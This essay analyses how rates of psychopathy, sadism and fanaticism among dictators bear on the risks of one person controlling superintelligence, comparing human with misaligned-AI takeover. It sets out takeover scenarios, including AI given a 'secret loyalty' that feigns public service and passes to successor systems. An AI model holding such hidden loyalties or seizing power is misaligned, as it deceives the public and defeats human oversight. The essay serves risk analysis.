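Ideology and war explain a good deal of the killing in Cambodia. The Khmer Rouge wanted to create a communist society at once, so they emptied the cities and abolished money. They had just won a brutal civil war, and their purges grew as the conflict with Vietnam worsened. But Vietnam's communists had also fought a long war and followed a related doctrine. After 1975 they sent hundreds of thousands of people to re-education camps, but they caused the deaths of a far smaller share of the population than the Khmer Rouge, under whom about a fifth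 of Cambodians died. The Khmer Rouge leaders' own version of communism made a large difference, and Pol Pot was only one of the people who shaped it.

Many Cambodians died of hunger, exhaustion and disease rather than execution. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a theoretical paper on how autocracies decay, includes Pol Pot's collectivisation among disasters that better-informed subordinates had no chance to prevent. In its model, repression and bad decisions reinforce each other. Cambodia followed a similar pattern. Frightened local officials handed over rice that their villages needed, and the leaders blamed the resulting hunger on saboteurs and killed more people. A ruler can start this cycle without enjoying suffering if he is sure of his plan and punishes people who report that it is failing.

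### Fanatics without dark traits

A fanatic is so certain of a belief that he will accept almost any harm for its sake. He may have normal compassion and still kill, because he thinks the deaths will save far more people later. If he is sincere, he should be willing to suffer for the cause himself and be callous only towards people his beliefs condemn. A psychopath is more likely to spare himself and to treat his friends badly too.

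*The perversion of utopia* (Devlin, 2020) describes two leaders of a radical Protestant sect that controlled the German town of Münster in the 1530s. Jan Matthys rode out against a besieging army with only 12 followers because he believed God would protect him, and the soldiers killed them all. His successor, Jan of Leiden, had a gold crown made while the town was close to famine, took 16 wives and sometimes beheaded offenders himself. Both men led the same sect during the same siege, but only Matthys clearly risked his life for his beliefs.

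Devlin applies the label "malignant narcissist" broadly. He uses it for Jan of Leiden, who lived in luxury, but also for Antônio Conselheiro, a Brazilian preacher who reportedly starved himself to death because his besieged followers were suffering. Devlin includes Conselheiro because hurting oneself can give a narcissist a feeling of power. If both luxury and self-starvation count as signs of malignant narcissism, the label could fit almost any fanatic.

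Lenin is a better example than Matthys or Conselheiro, neither of whom was responsible for killing on a twentieth-century scale. He lived modestly and disliked personal praise, but in August 1918 he ordered officials in Penza to publicly hang at least a hundred richer peasants to frighten others. There is no good evidence that he enjoyed the killing. A rater might still call him callous because of such orders, but that would be circular, since the trait is supposed to explain the orders. It is therefore hard to prove that any mass killer was a fanatic without dark traits, although fanaticism could plainly lead someone without those traits to kill.

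Althaus and Baumann reply that ideology and personality are hard to separate, because people with dark traits are drawn to violent ideologies. They cite studies in which sadistic and psychopathic traits predict support for political violence, and Machiavellianism and psychopathy predict support for neo-Nazis. They accept that an ideology might also make its followers more malevolent, but they think personality mostly influences ideology rather than the reverse, because beliefs change more easily. They add that rulers can make a doctrine more harmful, as Stalin and Mao did with Marxism.

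These studies fit their argument but can't show how large the effect is in a ruler. They mostly measure the attitudes of people who will never hold power, and a correlation doesn't show which came first. In July 1932 about 37% of German voters chose the Nazis, far too many for rare personality traits to explain. The argument may apply better to the small group who founded and led such movements.

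Althaus and Baumann also argue that psychopathy predicts ordinary murder, so it probably plays some part in large atrocities. But an ordinary murderer usually breaks the law and acts against the wishes of people around him, while a dictator can have thousands killed by officials who think they are doing their duty. A dictator may therefore do far more harm than an ordinary murderer even if he is less psychopathic.

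If dark traits lead a man to a violent ideology, and the ideology then leads him to kill, both are causes of the same deaths, so the deaths can't be divided between the two. Althaus and Baumann themselves think it plausible that extremist ideologies have had a much bigger impact on history than individual personalities. Stalin had a secret police to command only because the Bolsheviks ruled, but they would probably not have shot 700,000 people in sixteen months without him.

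## What do the trait rates imply for one person controlling superintelligence?

Stalin needed a party, a secret police and thousands of obedient officials to carry out the Great Terror. A ruler with superintelligence might need none of them. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought Centre for AI Strategy in Oxford, Rob Wiblin pointed out that even a dictator can't collect the taxes or hold the army's guns himself, so he has to care what other people think of him. If AI systems loyal to him did that work, he would hardly have to care. His character would then matter much more than any twentieth-century dictator's did.

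### Which people are the right comparison?

The chance that such a person would have dark traits depends on how he came to control the AI. He might have gained control through his job at a company or in government, as an existing dictator, or by seizing power.

Davidson explained to 80,000 Hours how the head of an AI company could gain this much control. Hundreds of people now help build a new AI model, and any of them might notice and report an attempt to misuse it. If obedient AI systems replaced these people, the head alone could decide the next system's goals. He could give it a "secret loyalty", so that it appeared to serve the public while working for him, and it could pass that loyalty on to every AI system it helped build.

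Company heads and elected officials usually get their jobs through peaceful competition, where dark traits seem to help only a little. In the earlier model of a contest with one winner in a million, a correlation of 0.1 to 0.16 between a dark trait and success means that about 6% to 10% of winners are in the top 2% of the population for that trait. That range is a reasonable first guess for these leaders, although nobody seems to have measured these traits in the people who run AI companies.

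The estimated rates are higher for a dictator already in office, at 5% to 30% for psychopathy and 2% to 15% for sadism. But those ranges describe some 500 dictators, most of whom ruled countries that could never have built the most advanced technology of their day. Only a few states could build superintelligence, so the character of two or three particular rulers and their successors matters more than an average for all dictators, which would have been a poor guide to Stalin and Mao in 1950.

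Someone who uses AI to seize power is a more worrying case, because most people with the opportunity probably wouldn't try. According to Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, the likeliest people to attempt it are the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and it could happen even in an established democracy. Suppose that a share p of the people with the opportunity have a dark trait, and that they are k times as likely as the others to try. Their share of those who try is then

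kp / (kp + 1 − p)

| Share with the trait among people who have the opportunity | Share among those who try, if k = 2 | If k = 5 | If k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 11% | 24% | 39% |
| 28% | 44% | 66% | 80% |

Nobody has measured k. It could be quite low, because a person without dark traits might also seize power if he believed a rival was about to do so and would rule worse. But even a moderate value of k makes a usurper from an ordinary company about as likely to have a dark trait as a typical dictator.

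An official can also become a usurper overnight. *By strong default, ASI will end liberal democracy* gives the example of a programme head at DARPA, the American defence research agency, who builds the first superintelligence and decides to keep the power for himself. If controlling the system lets him defeat any opponent, a president can't stop him by sending soldiers. His appointment by a democracy therefore offers limited reassurance.

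Superintelligence might also change which traits help people win power. Stalin spent years patiently outmanoeuvring his rivals, and a more impulsive man would probably have ruined his chances. An AI could do the planning for an impulsive man, so winning power would depend less on skill at intrigue and more on access to the system.

### A dictator whom nobody could stop

Althaus and Baumann ask readers to imagine Hitler or Stalin with aligned AGI and mind uploading. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly any intellectual task at least as well as people, and "aligned" here means that it does what its controller wants. Mind uploading, a hypothetical way of copying a person's mind into a computer, could make the dictator immortal. He might gain control of the Earth and eventually of the observable universe, and nobody would be left to restrain any sadistic tendencies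 he had.

Every twentieth-century dictator faced limits that a person controlling superintelligence would not. Stalin and Mao died, and milder rulers succeeded them. Foreign armies destroyed Hitler's regime, and in 1956 Moscow and Beijing forced Kim Il-sung to give way, at least for a few months. A ruler with superintelligence and an unlimited lifespan would have no successor and no foreign enemies strong enough to remove him.

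A malevolent leader could also do great harm before he had total control. Althaus and Baumann expect him to ignore warning signs while his engineers developed the AI, because people with psychopathic traits tend to take extreme risks. That would make the AI more likely to be misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its makers didn't intend. They also expect him to make threats more readily, which would make conflicts more likely to escalate. But they describe their scenarios as speculative, and say the evidence linking malevolent leaders to broader dangers, such as wars and arms races, is fairly weak.

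Althaus and Baumann worry most about people who are callous but not impulsive, and the usual rates of psychopathy may leave them out. Someone with all of the callous features on the PCL-R and none of the impulsive ones would score well below the cutoff.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) makes a similar argument that doesn't depend on dark traits. A misaligned AGI might take power from humanity, while an aligned one would give enormous power to whoever controlled it, and plausibly no human can be trusted with that much. If this is right, choosing a ruler without dark traits wouldn't solve the problem, because the power itself might corrupt him.

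### Davidson's case that AI might be the lesser evil

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Davidson questions the assumption that a human dictator would obviously be better than a misaligned AI that takes over the world. He first compares ordinary people with ordinary AI systems, and considers current AI systems nicer, more honest and less selfish. Evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty, while developers reward AI systems for being helpful, honest and harmless. Developers can also watch AI systems far more closely than society can watch a person.

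His article *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* drew many replies on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers often write. One commenter objected that current AI systems act nicely only because of their prompts and training, that users can easily get around this, and that we can't infer how a far more powerful AI would behave from a nice character in conversation. Another replied that if an AI plays the same role in every relevant situation, it has become that character.

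Davidson's argument is mainly about the kind of person or AI that would take over, not the average one. He thinks people willing to take over are more likely to have dark triad traits. One LessWrong commenter added that if a company built a very powerful model and guarded it badly, the person who ended up with it would be a thief able and willing to break into large companies or governments.

A takeover by an AI would also be a bad sign about its values, because it would suggest that its training had failed. Learning of a takeover could weaken the case for AI more than the case for humans, since we know much less about what AI systems will value. Suppose we score values on a scale where humans average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose AI systems are better on average, at 1, but our uncertainty about them is three times as wide, and only humans and AI systems below −1 would seize power.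 If both distributions follow bell curves, the humans who seize power average about −1.5 and the AI systems about −2.8. The AI systems that seize power are worse despite their higher overall average because more of the wider curve lies far below the cutoff.

Davidson considers this picture too simple. He thinks that whether people seize power depends less on how good their long-term aims are than on their respect for the law and other people's freedom. An AI that failed to learn to accept human control might therefore still have learned to care about human welfare. He also thinks that AI systems are less likely than humans to hurt people out of sadism or revenge, and that an AI clever enough to take over would avoid huge blunders. He admits that a human ruler could avoid them too by taking an AI's advice.

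Davidson only leans towards the view that an AI takeover would be less bad, and he describes an important weakness in his argument. Future AI systems may learn mostly from automated tasks, such as writing software, where a computer rewards success. This could give them drives such as finishing on time and using resources efficiently. An AI acting mainly on those drives might fill the future with activity worth almost nothing to people.

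### The case for a human ruler

Some LessWrong commenters considered a human takeover better on average over all the ways it might go. One recalled that various people on the forum had already reached that conclusion. The same commenter thought Davidson's own arguments supported it, though with significant uncertainty.

Most people, as Davidson accepts, value ordinary good things such as friendship, games and love. A ruler with even a little goodwill could make everybody rich without noticing the cost. Almost nobody wants humanity to die out, but an AI that took over might cause extinction because people were in the way of some other goal.

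Another commenter doubted that history shows how an unconstrained ruler would behave, because Hitler protected his inner circle partly out of need. The commenter thought Hitler might well have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with an AI he preferred. The main reply was that nearly everything people want beyond physical comfort, such as being loved or feared, involves other people, so a dictator would keep some of them alive. As long as they survived, things could still improve. But an AI might be a better companion than a human, and then even a lonely dictator wouldn't need people.

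People also disagree about how strange an AI's values would be. Davidson expects AI systems to care about things that humans can recognise, because people and machines learn many of the same concepts. His critics point to systems that learned something other than what their trainers intended, such as a program that was supposed to identify tumours but learned to identify the rulers in the photographs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that a badly aligned system could pursue goals that no human wants. Such an AI could be dangerous without being conscious or enjoying hurting anyone.

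Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, commented that Davidson's conclusion is correct if alignment is easy but wrong if it is hard, because hard alignment would make an AI takeover more likely and the AI's values worse if one happened. He expected alignment to become harder as companies relied more on reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a system for getting results. Companies have since come to rely on it more. Another commenter agreed that more reinforcement learning would make alignment harder, but thought that developers could still control an AI's values through its training data.

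In some cases, this disagreement matters more than the rate of dark traits. If alignment is so hard that an AI takeover would almost certainly kill everyone, a human ruler is better unless he is likely to do something worse than extinction. If alignment is fairly easy, an AI that takes over may still have absorbed a good deal of human morality, and a ruler with dark traits could easily be worse.

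### Dark traits under abundance

Davidson also raises an important objection to his own argument. People with dark traits often behave badly to get something. A ruler who already had very advanced technology and more wealth than he could use would have less reason to mistreat anyone, so he might behave better once his power was secure.

Much of the cruelty in the twentieth century had a practical purpose, such as getting names from prisoners or discouraging dissent. A ruler with superintelligence could find out about any plot without torture and wouldn't need terror to keep people obedient. But he also wouldn't need their work or loyalty, which have often given dictators a reason to keep people alive and reasonably content.

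Abundance would affect the four traits differently. Machiavellianism should lose most of its importance, because someone who has everything and can't lose it gains little by deceiving people. Kim would have had no reason to make the promises he gave in 1956 and then broke if nobody could have removed him.

A narcissist would still want admiration. He might be generous to win it, or punish people for not applauding enough. Mao wasn't short of anything when he relaunched the Great Leap Forward after Peng Dehuai criticised it, so if wounded pride was his motive, more wealth wouldn't have stopped him.

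A psychopath's indifference would be less dangerous if he didn't want anything that other people had. He could feed them all at almost no cost, or have his AI do it, and forget about them. They would still be in danger if they ever got in the way of something he wanted.

Sadism is the trait that abundance does least to control. Wealth doesn't remove a sadist's motive, and only makes it easier to act on.

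The ruler would also have to feel secure, not just be secure. By 1937 Stalin had defeated all his main rivals, but he killed far more people after that than before. A ruler as suspicious as Stalin might doubt his AI's loyalty, and with some reason, since it could be secretly loyal to someone else. He might also kill a great many people before he felt safe.

Better information could prevent some disasters. Mao's officials reported harvests that didn't exist, which a superintelligent adviser wouldn't do. But Peng Dehuai told Mao the truth and lost his job for it. A ruler who reacted like Mao could order his AI to stop contradicting him.

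In the studies described earlier, power over others was associated with more aggression, and control over one's own life was associated with less. This research doesn't settle whether such a ruler would improve, because a dictator with superintelligence would have more of both kinds of power than anyone in history.

One LessWrong commenter suggested that even a cruel ruler might spoil only a small part of the future, because power-seeking people can have terrible plans for those around them but rarely care what happens in other galaxies. The places the dictator saw for himself would be bad, those close enough to communicate with him somewhat better, and most of the universe pretty good. Another commenter disagreed, because many people have strong and sometimes ugly opinions about how everyone should live. Someone obsessed with power might also want every galaxy's resources for himself and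 leave no room for anyone else. This objection applies more to Hitler and Mao, who both had plans for whole societies, than to a petty tyrant who only enjoys bullying his servants.

### Would a cruel ruler change his mind?

David Althaus doubts that we can rely on a ruler to regret his cruelty, even if he had centuries to think and a superintelligent adviser. In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, he distinguishes people who dislike their malevolent urges and would change them if they could from people who approve of them and regard empathy as weakness. A sadist in the second group might ask his AI to make sure that he never changed. Althaus doesn't know how common each group is.

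Althaus quotes Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, making much the same point. Karnofsky sees no reason to assume that a head of state with really bad values would become nice after gaining wealth or power, or even after uploading his mind.

Fanatics may be even harder to change than sadists, because their ideologies forbid doubt. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes an imaginary religious dictator who gains control of superintelligence in 2040, after overseeing the torture and execution of thousands. Some researchers have proposed that an AI should serve what a person would want if he knew more and thought longer. To do this for the dictator, the AI might have to persuade him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities, and he might much prefer an AI that changed the world to match his beliefs.

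A fanatic without any dark traits could also want to cause extreme suffering, because he thinks his enemies deserve it. The same essay includes a survey of 3,082 adults in six countries, of whom 1,084 qualified for the analysis. The researchers counted respondents who agreed that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish evil people forever, and who also said in separate questions that the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain forever and that at least 1% of humanity deserved this. Between 11% and 14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan met all these conditions, as did 19% to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

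These rates are much higher than the 2% assumed earlier for sadism, but saying in a survey that one would create hell is very different from creating it. The samples were not representative, many people gave inconsistent answers, and some may have answered without thinking. Wanting to create hell correlated with sadism at only 0.25, so the two shared about 6% of their variance. The wish for eternal punishment therefore seems to come mostly from something other than sadism. If a few rulers would act on that wish, the rate of sadism understates how many would deliberately cause suffering.

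Althaus worries less about purely selfish rulers, because other people could trade with them. For example, people who cared about suffering could give a selfish ruler resources in return for using a slightly less efficient technology that caused less suffering. This would work only if several groups still had resources of their own, because someone who controlled everything would have no need to trade.

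### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation shows how much the rate of dark traits matters to the choice between a human ruler and a misaligned AI. Suppose that a benign ruler's future is worth 1, and that a misaligned AI leaves a future worth 0, with nothing good or bad in it. A malevolent ruler's future is worth −s, so that s = 1 means it is exactly as bad as a benign ruler's future is good. If the ruler is malevolent with probability p, the expected value of human rule is

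(1 − p) × 1 − p × s

This equals 0, the value of the misaligned AI's future, when

s = (1 − p) / p

In the one-in-a-million contest, 6% of winners are high in a dark trait if the trait's correlation with success is 0.1, 28% if it is 0.3, and 69% if it is 0.5. The corresponding break-even values of s are about 16, 2.6 and 0.45.

If the chance that the ruler is malevolent (p) is 6%, which might be a reasonable estimate for a company head who never tried to seize power, human rule is better in expectation than a misaligned AI unless a malevolent ruler's future is more than 16 times as bad as a benign ruler's is good. If p is 69%, which might be reasonable for a dictator who used AI to conquer the world, the misaligned AI is better even if the malevolent ruler's future is only half as bad as the benign ruler's is good.

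The result therefore depends heavily on s, which is partly a moral judgement. Under the formula, the highest acceptable p is 1 / (1 + s). Someone who thinks the worst futures are as bad as the best are good (s = 1) should prefer human rule as long as p is below 50%. Someone who gives extreme suffering 100 times as much weight (s = 100) should accept a p of at most about 1%, which is lower than any of the estimates for winners.

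A cruel ruler who lost interest in distant places would lower s considerably. Suppose he devoted 1% of all resources to causing suffering and left the rest to people who used it well. The future would still be good on balance if each unit of resources spent on suffering did less than 99 times as much harm as a unit spent well did good.

The calculation so far treats everyone who is high in a dark trait as malevolent, which is probably too harsh. A vain or manipulative ruler might waste a great deal without making the future worse than an empty one. Suppose that only sadists produce negative value, that they make up a share q of rulers, and that other rulers with dark traits leave a future worth v. The break-even point becomes

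s = [(1 − p) + (p − q) × v] / q

The table uses p = 28% and the earlier low, middle and high estimates for sadism among dictators.

| Share of rulers who are sadists | Break-even s if other dark rulers' futures are worth 0 | If they are worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 36 | 42.5 |
| 6% | 12 | 14 |
| 15% | 4.8 | 5.2 |

The break-even point was 2.6 when every ruler with a dark trait counted as malevolent, so this change favours human rule in every row. The result depends heavily on the share of sadists, which is the least certain of the estimates, and only slightly on how much the other dark rulers waste. q would also have to include rulers who aren't sadists but want to punish their enemies forever.

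The misaligned AI's future might not be worth exactly 0 either. It could be good if the AI had absorbed some human values, which one LessWrong commenter thought was more likely in worlds where developers had narrowly failed to align it. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) gives another reason for hope. In its model, a misaligned and greedy superintelligence decides whether to trade with humans or steal from them, and catastrophe isn't inevitable even though the AI is stronger than people and no outside authority can enforce a bargain. But the future could also be worth less than 0. In an essay on training AI systems, Althaus warns that a misaligned system with some sadistic traits would be more harmful than one that only wanted to make paper clips.

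If the misaligned AI's future is worth m, human rule breaks even when

s = (1 − p − m) / p

| Chance that the ruler is malevolent | Break-even s if m = −0.5 | If m = 0 | If m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 24 | 16 | 7.3 |
| 28% | 4.4 | 2.6 | 0.79 |
| 69% | 1.2 | 0.45 | Below 0 |

In the last cell, the misaligned AI is better even if a malevolent ruler's future is merely worthless, because human rule would then be worth only 0.31 on average. When p is 28%, raising m from 0 to 0.5 lowers the break-even point from 2.6 to 0.79. Raising p from 28% to 56% with m at 0 would lower it by the same amount. Uncertainty about the AI's values can therefore matter as much as uncertainty about the ruler's.
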